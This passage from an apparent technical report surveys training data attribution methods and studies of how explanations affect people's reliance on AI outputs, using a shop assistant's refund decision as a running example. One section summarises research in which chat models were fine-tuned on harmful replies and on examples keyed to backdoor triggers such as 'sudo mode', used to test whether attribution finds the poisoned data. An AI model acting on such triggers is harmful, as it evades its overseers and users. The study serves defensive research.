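2. Train a second copy for ten steps of gradient ascent, which makes the reply less likely.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both copies.
4. Rank the examples by the absolute difference:

score(z) = |L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊)|

Here θ₋ are the weights after descent and θ₊ the weights after ascent. Reversing the question makes sense because, when f is the loss on the reply, swapping the reply and the training example in the influence formula leaves the result unchanged. DABGO also scales each step by a rough measure of curvature that ignores all interactions between weights.

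Berdoz and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts from Project Gutenberg, then had the models write short passages. To evaluate a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measured the percentage change in the passage's probability. They compared DABGO with TrackStar, the search-engine score BM25, and Gecko, which compares text embeddings.

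| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO did best for longer lists, while word matching found the best single example on Wikipedia and Gecko found the best one on Gutenberg. The measure somewhat favours DABGO, since both rely on a few training steps and treat rises and falls the same. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model without the top examples for four Gutenberg passages, and removing DABGO's top examples raised the loss most. This check covers few passages, but it doesn't share the measure's bias.

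Using the absolute value makes the scores less useful as explanations. A manual with instructions to honour promises and one with instructions to ignore them might both score highly, and the ranking wouldn't show which had made the refund more likely. DABGO also needs two full passes over the training data for each reply, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for industrial models.

The choice of method strongly affects which documents someone sees. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods based on gradients, internal states, embeddings and word overlap agreed little with one another, and the level of agreement varied by task. A supervisor who sees the top three documents from only one method might well have seen three different ones with another.

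### Attribution for a chat assistant

The influence formula assumes one set of training data and one loss. But an assistant is trained in several stages, and its final weights don't minimise the loss of any earlier stage. Fine-tuning is especially difficult because, as Grosse and colleagues explain, many different sets of weights would fit the small fine-tuning dataset. The weights the model ends up with depend on the training algorithm and on what the model learned in pretraining, and current influence functions don't account for this.

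The stages may also contribute different things. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the hypothesis that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while instruction tuning sets style and format. As evidence, it describes an experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a 65-billion-weight model into a capable assistant. In the refund case, the idea that a business should keep its word could come from millions of web pages, and the habit of agreeing with customers from a few hundred rated replies. A search of only one stage would then miss one of these influences.

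Some methods train the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, so each pair has a loss and a gradient, and the formula applies. In reinforcement learning, preference data can affect the assistant much less directly. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, uses 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset but none of its replies or ratings. The model writes its own replies, and a separate reward model scores them. If raters taught that reward model to favour accommodating answers, their ratings would never appear in the assistant's own training data. To trace their influence, an engineer would have to estimate how each rating changed the reward model, and then how the changed rewards altered the assistant.

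*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning as a critical gap in attribution research and proposes scoring the replies that the model samples during training. These scores could show that the assistant earned high rewards for approving refunds, but not why the reward model gave those rewards.

For an ordinary reply, the top three documents may account for very little of the total influence. In Grosse and colleagues' scoring, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, none of the passages they found for eight plotted queries reached 1, and scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise of about 10 percent, were rare. Famous quotations were a partial exception, because the top 100 passages all contained nearly the same text, but the influence was still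 shared among many copies. Grouping documents by theme would be more informative, but a group's effect has to be estimated for the group as a whole, as the example with two refunds showed.

Finally, researchers can't examine most of the training data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that providers disclose little about how they train on human preferences. Even with full access, a complete search would be impractical. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights, scored a sample of 5 million documents because covering all the pretraining data was intractable.

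A shop that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own past conversations can at least score each one for its influence on the reply. If several of the highest-scoring conversations show staff honouring a promise, the shop can fine-tune the model again without them and check whether the reply changes. If no conversation stands out, the cause may lie in training data that the shop has never seen.

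## Checking influence estimates by retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would change if its training data changed, and a developer can test the prediction by changing the data. Suppose the shop has fine-tuned an open-weight model on 5,000 past conversations, and an influence method has ranked them by how much they seem to have raised the probability of the refund. The test has five steps:

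1. Remove the 100 highest-scoring conversations and fine-tune the original model again on the other 4,900.
2. Do the same after removing 100 random conversations instead.
3. Estimate the probability of a refund under each model by sampling many replies to the kettle message.
4. Subtract one refund rate from the other.
5. Repeat with several seeds, the random numbers that set the order of the training data, using the same seed for both models each time.

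Suppose the refund rate averages 89 percent after retraining without the random group and 64 percent after retraining without the top group. The gaps for five seeds are 26, 23, 27, 22 and 27 points, which average 25 points with a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 28. The top group therefore clearly matters more to the refund rate than a random one.

The random group is needed because removing any 100 conversations changes the model a little. But a random group may still be too easy a comparison. If all of the top 100 ended in refunds, removing them makes refunds rarer in the training data, which could lower the refund rate even if the method found nothing specific to this case. A better control is 100 random conversations that also ended in refunds.

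*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports a typical retraining check. It ranks blocks of Wikipedia text by their total influence on 50 test blocks and removes the top 50 to 300 in steps of 50. After each removal, it fine-tunes GPT-2 again and compares the perplexity with that after random removals.

### Why one conversation is too little to measure

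Two training runs on identical data can give noticeably different models, and this variation is usually larger than the effect of one example among thousands. Suppose the refund rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and removing one conversation lowers it by 0.1 points. To get a standard error of half the effect, the shop would need 20,000 runs with the conversation and 20,000 without it. If removing 100 such conversations together lowers the rate by 10 points, two runs with them and two without give the same relative precision.

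Training the full and reduced models with the same seed cancels some of the noise, but the check still takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. It trained one full model and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 seeds, a total of 2,550 training runs.

Removing a single training example can have a real effect that is hard to detect in any one retraining run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained to predict the properties of concrete. The predicted effects of removing single examples had almost no correlation with the changes in individual retrained models, but averages over a very large number of runs did shift slightly, and the attribution method partly predicted those shifts. Noise between training runs also affects the influence scores themselves.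 *f-INE* (2025) warns that data with a low score in one run may matter in the next, so deleting it could unexpectedly harm the model.

### Comparing predictions over many subsets

The most common test avoids single examples by removing half the data at a time. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe this measure, the linear datamodeling score. A tester draws many random halves of the training data and retrains the model on each. The predicted result for a subset S is the sum of its examples' scores:

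G(S) = Σ_z∈S score(z)

The tester then ranks the subsets by G(S) and by the retrained models' actual output on a query, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The final score is the average correlation over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its rankings had no correlation with the actual ones on average.

Training noise lowers this score even when the attribution method is perfect. If ρ is the correlation without noise, ν the ratio of noise variance to real variance between subsets, and R the number of runs averaged for each subset, then the expected correlation is

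ρ_R = ρ / √(1 + ν/R)

The formula holds for ordinary correlation, and Vary and colleagues converted the result to rank correlation. For an image classifier, they estimated ν at 3.43, so the measured correlation would be only 48 percent of the true correlation with one run per subset and 77 percent with five. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text was much less noisy, with ν at 0.39. By estimating and correcting for the noise, they reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

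On the GPT-2 task, EK-FAC influence estimates averaged over ten models scored 0.464. By the formula above, removing the noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so noise explains little of the shortfall from 1. Influence functions therefore predict a good deal about how this model responds to changes in its training data, but they miss more than they predict.

The score is also weak evidence about the few documents at the top of a list, which are what a user would see. A method could predict the combined effect of thousands of examples fairly well and still rank the wrong three first. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the score drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that better agreement with retraining results doesn't guarantee better retrieval,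 because those results are noisy.

### What influence functions approximate

Noise is not the only reason for a poor match. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between an influence estimate and retraining without the example into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the initial weights, whereas an influence function starts from the finished ones. A network has many good solutions, and retraining may reach a different one.
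- **Damping.** The constant that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. If training then continues without the example, much of the change comes from the extra training.
- **Linearization.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

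They measured the five parts on networks for regression, image reconstruction, image classification and language modelling. The first three accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. For logistic regression, which has a single best solution, all five were small.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question, and answer it well. They call the quantity behind it the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the weights θ that minimise

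(1/n) Σ_i D_i(θ, θ_s) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s are the finished model's weights. D_i measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction, and λ is the damping. These weights describe the same nearby model that Grosse and colleagues later used to test EK-FAC, here with z counting for slightly less.

The table shows how well influence estimates of the change in test loss correlated with three versions of the ground truth, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

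| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples, one at a time, so the figures in the first two columns are rough. Training noise, which later studies averaged out, may also explain some of the mismatch in those columns. The figures in the last column are consistently high, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

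High scores are still useful for finding suspicious or mislabelled examples, because this doesn't depend on what a model trained from scratch would have done. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view through theory, showing that influence functions lose predictive power as training goes on, even when the training has no randomness. But they also found that a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples were enough to correct wrong predictions by language and vision models.

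The shop could therefore use the scores to choose which conversations to inspect, or to correct a bad habit in the assistant. It couldn't use them to tell a customer "without this conversation, you would have been refused". Adding up the scores of a large group wouldn't support that claim either. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error grew sharply as they removed more of the data, so the formula is least accurate at predicting the total effect of groups large enough to measure. The ranking may still identify the right group, but the shop would have to retrain the model to find the size of the effect.

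### Poor results on fine-tuned chat models

The most negative evidence comes from models similar to the shop's. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then tested whether three influence methods could trace an output to training examples of the right kind.

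In one task, the method had to use a harmful reply to find the few harmful examples mixed in with ordinary instructions. In another, it had to find training examples of the same class, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. In the last, some training prompts contained trigger phrases such as "sudo mode", and the method had to find the examples with the same trigger. Li and colleagues compared the influence methods with RepSim, which ranks examples by the similarity of their internal representations. The table gives the share of Llama 2 outputs for which the top-ranked example was of the right kind.

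| Task | Three influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations, ten classes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, ten classes | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

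For a reply with instructions for insider trading, one influence method's top example was advice on recycling paper, and the top example for the other two was an explanation of linear regression. RepSim's top example was instructions for stealing someone's identity.

The emotion task is reasonably open to the objection that examples of the same kind needn't be the most influential ones, and that a similarity method will naturally find them. The objection is weak for harmful replies. Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 0.48 percent of test prompts after training on ordinary examples alone and to 90.48 percent after training on the mixture, so the harmful examples as a group were certainly responsible. Random choice would have found a harmful example 8 percent of the time in the second row, so a score of 0.1 percent means that the method tended to select harmless examples over harmful ones.

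With Mistral and 8 percent harmful data, RepSim's top-ranked example was correct 96.0 percent of the time. But only 16.1 percent of its top 20 examples were harmful, so a supervisor who read the whole list would see mostly irrelevant text.

Li and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, so damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix, and influence functions reduce to comparing gradients. This is consistent with the finding that methods with and without a Hessian score similarly. But low rank alone doesn't guarantee this reduction, because the gradients can point in the few directions with strong curvature. The second is that nobody knows whether fine-tuning has converged, and the influence methods' accuracy did fluctuate during training while RepSim's stayed high.

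Their third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in weights don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and ordinary fine-tuning each moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful fine-tuning undid its safety training. This argument is less convincing because the influence formula multiplies the change in the weights by the slope of the reply's probability. Two changes of equal length can therefore have very different predicted effects if their directions differ.

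### Training with and without the relevant text

Li and colleagues mostly had to assume which examples mattered. In a controlled study in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues first used retraining to establish which ones did. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another on only the text without that property. They then took the test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions identified the removed text as influential.

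Filtering worked well for most of the grammar. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86 to 54 percent. Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, and just 261 facts met the test's conditions.

On average, influence functions favoured the relevant text, but the share of the top ten examples that contained the property varied widely. It reached 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", 51 percent for "anymore" and for a type of question, and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35 percent. Searching for shared words found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

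Many of the remaining examples were related more loosely. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks more like a flaw in the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length.

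These results are more encouraging than Li's, perhaps partly because of the choice of approximation. K-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test, was the most reliable method here, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. But the models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each with only one seed. They also classified the loosely related sentences by content and did not retrain to check whether those sentences had helped.

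### Removing the indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran that missing test for grammar. They trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the sentences by influence, set aside those that contained the phenomenon, and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the data. As a control, they removed a random group of sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words. In all, they trained 270 models with different groups removed, each with the same starting weights and data order as the model it was compared with.

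Removing the influential group lowered accuracy more than removing the random one for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with the most similar vocabulary lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, since accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own group was removed, compared with 0.3 when another phenomenon's group was removed.

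This is strong evidence that influence functions can find text that matters but isn't an obvious source. Dai and colleagues ranked the sentences with one set of test items and measured the damage with another, so the method couldn't succeed just by fitting the items it had seen. In the shop's data, conversations without any promise might likewise have trained the assistant to give way to customers who mention one.

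The validation tested blocks of 60,000 sentences, so it doesn't show that any one sentence in a block mattered. Dai and colleagues also say that higher scores don't necessarily predict larger drops. The drops were largest where the models had barely learned the grammar, so some of these large drops may reflect fragile patterns tied to the test's sentence templates.

No comparable test exists for single replies in conversation. The closest is Kowal and colleagues' work on filtering assistant conversations, which measured a trait of the whole model after training on selected subsets. Berdoz and colleagues point out that generated text can combine facts, style and structure that no single training example contains, so there may be no correct top-ranked document.

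### Twelve methods and their lists

A correct list is rarely available, but we can still check whether different methods produce the same one. In the comparison of 12 methods mentioned earlier, Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between the four families, which use gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion weights on each of five datasets (general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing) and used every method to score 1,000 training documents.

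Within a family, the methods' rankings agreed moderately overall, and the pattern was similar across all seven models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within families. Across families, only pairings between shared words and text embeddings exceeded 65 percent.

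Even those figures overstate how much the methods agree. The predictor learns, for each test case, whether to follow the other method's order or reverse it, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would get a perfect score. On general instructions, the dataset most like an assistant's training data, predictability between two gradient methods was only 56 percent, although both make the same kind of comparison and one just adds a curvature correction.

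Schoenegger and Roth did not measure which methods were more accurate, and methods can agree on a list that is wrong. But when methods disagree this much, a single list reflects the choice of method as much as the model. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and publish the list that supports a desired claim. An honest developer who picks the fastest method can unintentionally mislead people in the same way.

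Anyone who shows a user a list of influential documents should therefore name the method that produced it and describe the documents as ones the method ranks highly, not as the sources of the reply. A second list from a different family of methods is worth including, even if the two lists share no documents, because it shows the user how uncertain the attribution is. Matches from OLMoTrace, which belongs to the shared-words family, need the same label.

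If the shop's two lists disagree about the refund, it can test both on its own fine-tuning data. It removes the top 100 conversations on one list, fine-tunes again with several seeds and measures the refund rate. It then does the same for the other list and for 100 randomly chosen refund conversations. If removing neither list's top conversations lowers the rate more than removing the random ones, the shop should show the customer neither list.

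## Comparing explanation types with human and model readers

Suppose a supervisor at the shop reviews the assistant's refund decisions and can overturn them. The shop could show the supervisor the assistant's self-explanation, three similar past conversations, both, or neither. It first has to decide what the explanation is for, because an explanation that people like may not help them predict what the assistant will do or catch its mistakes.

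### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations often merge four outcomes that need separate measurements:

- The reader likes the explanation and rates it as clear or helpful.
- The reader trusts the system.
- The reader can predict what the system will do with other inputs.
- The reader decides correctly when the system is wrong.

Text can improve the first two even if it contains no information about how the system reached its reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe personal problems to a chatbot, once about a habit and once about a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion appeared. The panel showed a sentence or two about the chatbot's values, such as an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies. The model wrote this text in response to a separate prompt, so it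 wasn't the reasoning behind the suggestion. The prompt for the suggestion itself was the same in all three groups.

The chatbot still scored 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust when the panel stressed expertise, and 61.7 without the panel. Emotionally supportive statements raised its warmth rating from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. One participant wrote that the expert tone "increased my willingness to follow" the suggestion. Cox and colleagues did not measure whether the suggestions were good or whether anyone acted on them.

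### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only the explanation. Every group should judge the same replies, because some mistakes are easier to spot than others. The explanations should be about equally long, or the longer one may do better just because it holds the reader's attention. One group should see no explanation. Given the result with the thinking panel, a group that sees uninformative text of the same length would also be useful.

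*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) adds three rules for tests of prediction. Readers should see explanations for different cases from the ones they have to predict, so that the explanations can't reveal the answers. The model should be wrong on half the cases, as in Yin and Neubig's test. Readers should have to predict every case, because otherwise an explanation that applies to only a few inputs looks better than it is.

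Tests of decisions need enough wrong replies too. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 20 supervisors in each group review 20 decisions each. A group then makes only about 20 judgments of wrong decisions. If it catches half of them, the 95 percent interval runs from about 28 to 72 percent. With 8 wrong decisions out of 20, the group makes 160 such judgments and the interval narrows to about 42 to 58 percent. (Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.)

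A test with this many mistakes doesn't reproduce ordinary use, so the shop should report right and wrong decisions separately and combine them afterwards:

A = p · A_right + (1 − p) · A_wrong

Here p is the share of the assistant's decisions that are right. A_right is the share of those right decisions that supervisors judge correctly, and A_wrong is the same share for its wrong decisions. The formula can't correct for supervisors who become more suspicious because they see so many mistakes.

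### Prototypes and important words

Hase and Bansal followed their own rules in a study of 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. The analysed data included 2,166 predictions by these participants. One model labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. In the first of two tests, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new inputs, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second, they predicted the model's output for an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

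There were five kinds of explanation. LIME lists important words or features with weights. Anchor gives a condition under which the output almost always stays the same. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method shows the case most similar to the input from a set of typical cases. The composite combines all four. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, and their average ratings out of 7.

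| Explanation | New inputs | Edited inputs | Rating, film reviews | Rating, income records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

The prototypes' gain on edited inputs was statistically significant, as was LIME's gain of 11.3 points on income records when both tests were combined. But these were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Ratings did not reliably show how useful an explanation was. On the income records, prototypes had the lowest rating. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that raising a rating from 4 to 5 is associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 points in correct predictions, so there may be no relationship.

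The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The prototype method explained this with a similar review, of a film that "isn't a great movie" but is perfectly acceptable, and marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two similar. With prototypes or LIME, five of six responses correctly predicted that an edited version would stay positive, up from three of six. For another review, the method found a prototype but no important words, so participants had no clear way to tell what the two reviews had in common.

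The prototypes had two advantages that the shop's similar conversations would lack. They explained a separate model that classifies each input by its nearest prototype, so the case shown did determine the output. They also often came with a list of the words that mattered. A supervisor might find it harder to learn anything from three kettle conversations without such a list.

Van der Waa and colleagues compared rule-based and example-based explanations more directly in *Evaluating XAI* (2021), using a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation.

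### InterroLang and its six guessers

In *InterroLang*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a tool that lets people question a classifier in ordinary language. They used it with three classifiers. One labelled lines from everyday conversations by dialogue act (such as a question or a request), one answered yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and one flagged offensive tweets. Users could ask for explanations such as a written rationale, the most important words, a counterfactual that changes the label, or similar training examples.

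Ten students first rated individual answers from the tool. Six people, including four of the paper's authors, then each guessed a classifier's output for nine inputs. They saw explanations in random order and guessed when they felt ready, typically after about four turns.

| Explanation | Rated helpful by students | Correct guesses | Rated helpful by guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 62.5% | 94.7% | 68.4% |
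| Important words | 42.3% | 91.4% | 82.9% |
| Similar examples | 45.6% | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| Counterfactual | 27.0% | 85.0% | 25.0% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rationales helped most, but their data provide little support for ranking the explanation types. The percentages are consistent with 18 correct guesses out of 19 for rationales and 23 out of 26 for similar examples, a difference of two errors. A single guess could also count towards several types of explanation, and nobody guessed without seeing an explanation. Counterfactuals did badly partly because the software often failed to find an edit that changed the label.

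The test also favoured rationales, because participants guessed the output for the same input that the explanation was about, and a rationale can reveal that output. In the paper's example, the rationale for an offensive tweet mentions "multiple instances of insults". A different language model wrote these rationales to justify the classifier's output, so the results show how well a plausible justification reveals a label, but not what the classifier relied on.

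Dialogue-act classification at least involves conversation, but the classifier labels someone else's line instead of producing a reply. The guessing results also combine all three tasks, so they don't show which explanation type worked best on dialogue acts.

### Attributions and rationales with a model as reader

Human studies of this kind are small because people are slow and expensive, but a model can read far more explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used GPT-5 mini as the reader to compare two ways of producing natural-language explanations.

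To produce a verbalized attribution, software alters parts of a passage to find which ones affect the model's answer most, then inserts those parts into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A self-generated rationale is text the model itself writes, either as reasoning before its answer or as a short explanation after it. Hong and Roth asked three open models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 question pairs.

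| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Short explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-R1, the second reader for the Llama explanations, also gained most from reasoning text, followed by whole sentences. Rewriting the attributions in smoother English removed most of their benefit, which Hong and Roth take as evidence that fluency doesn't make an explanation useful. But GPT-4o mini had to do the rewriting in a single concise sentence, so it may have dropped useful wording from the passage.

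The lead for reasoning text is probably overstated. The reader had the passage and could have tried to answer the second question itself, as the work on simulators that bypass explanations suggests. Reasoning text that covers the relevant facts would help it do so. Llama's reasoning improved predictions by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain wasn't specific to Llama. In one of the paper's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning text already states that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The explanations also differed in length.

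The study is still useful for the shop because it suggests that an explanation saying "the assistant relied mainly on this sentence" and then quoting the customer's remark about the promise would be more informative than a list of highlighted words. But the study doesn't include example-based explanations, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely a model's predictions match a person's. Testing with a model reader also can't show whether a supervisor would trust the explanation too much.

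### Explanations and retrieved passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested decisions directly. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Depending on the group, participants saw only the claim, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5 with its verdict, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two explanations arguing opposite sides. (These two-sided explanations argue about a fact, unlike Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations.)

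Overall, readers judged 74 percent of claims correctly with explanations and 73 percent with paragraphs, compared with 59 percent when they saw only the claim. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.5 with paragraphs. But the results differed sharply when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong.

| Shown with the claim | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
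| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations of both sides | 73% | 56% |

By the formula above, readers are more accurate with explanations than with paragraphs when 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) is greater than 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p), that is, when the model's accuracy p is above about 0.70. GPT-3.5 was right on 78 percent of the claims, so readers did slightly better with explanations. If a newer model were right 95 percent of the time and readers behaved the same way, their accuracy would be nearly 7 points higher with explanations. They would still accept about two-thirds of the model's errors, which may be unacceptable if a single error could do serious harm.

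When participants overcame a wrong explanation, it was most often because they noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York false, then gave details that confirmed it. Also showing participants the paragraphs raised their accuracy on wrongly explained claims from 35 to 43 percent, but the increase wasn't significant. Explanations of both sides significantly improved accuracy on these claims but lowered it by 14 points when GPT-3.5 was right.

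*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar effects for language models' answers to questions. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including wrong ones, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

The passages and sources in these studies are evidence about the world, not similar conversations or training documents, so the results don't show how well example-based explanations work. The explanations are also arguments for an answer and don't describe how the model reached it.

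### Citations and code

A chatbot can also cite a record of the calculation behind a claim. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to a website. When a user hovers over a figure in its answer, such as the share of shoppers who abandon their carts, a panel shows the steps that produced the figure. Two experiments, each with 90 people, compared these citations with showing the program code and with giving no explanation.

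In the first experiment, people rated ten correct claims on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). The average rating was 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. Because all the claims were correct, these ratings can't show whether people were checking them or were simply impressed by having something to look at. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong.

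| Average rating | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Accuracy of wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong claims as more accurate than the correct ones. People who saw citations rated the correct claims almost five points higher than the wrong ones, and people who saw code rated them about two and a half points higher. However, the citation group also saw the wrong claims in red and the inconsistency marked in the panel, and this warning alone might have produced much of the effect. In the code group, 16 of the 30 people had little or no programming experience, so many of them could hardly have used the code to find a mistake.

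The last row shows why trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. The people who were best at recognising errors rated the chatbot least reliable, which was reasonable because it was wrong 40 percent of the time. Law and colleagues measured only these ratings, and caution that the ratings don't show whether people would make better decisions.

### Recovering from wrong answers to puzzles

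Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured decisions on two kinds of reasoning problem. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the important regions. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

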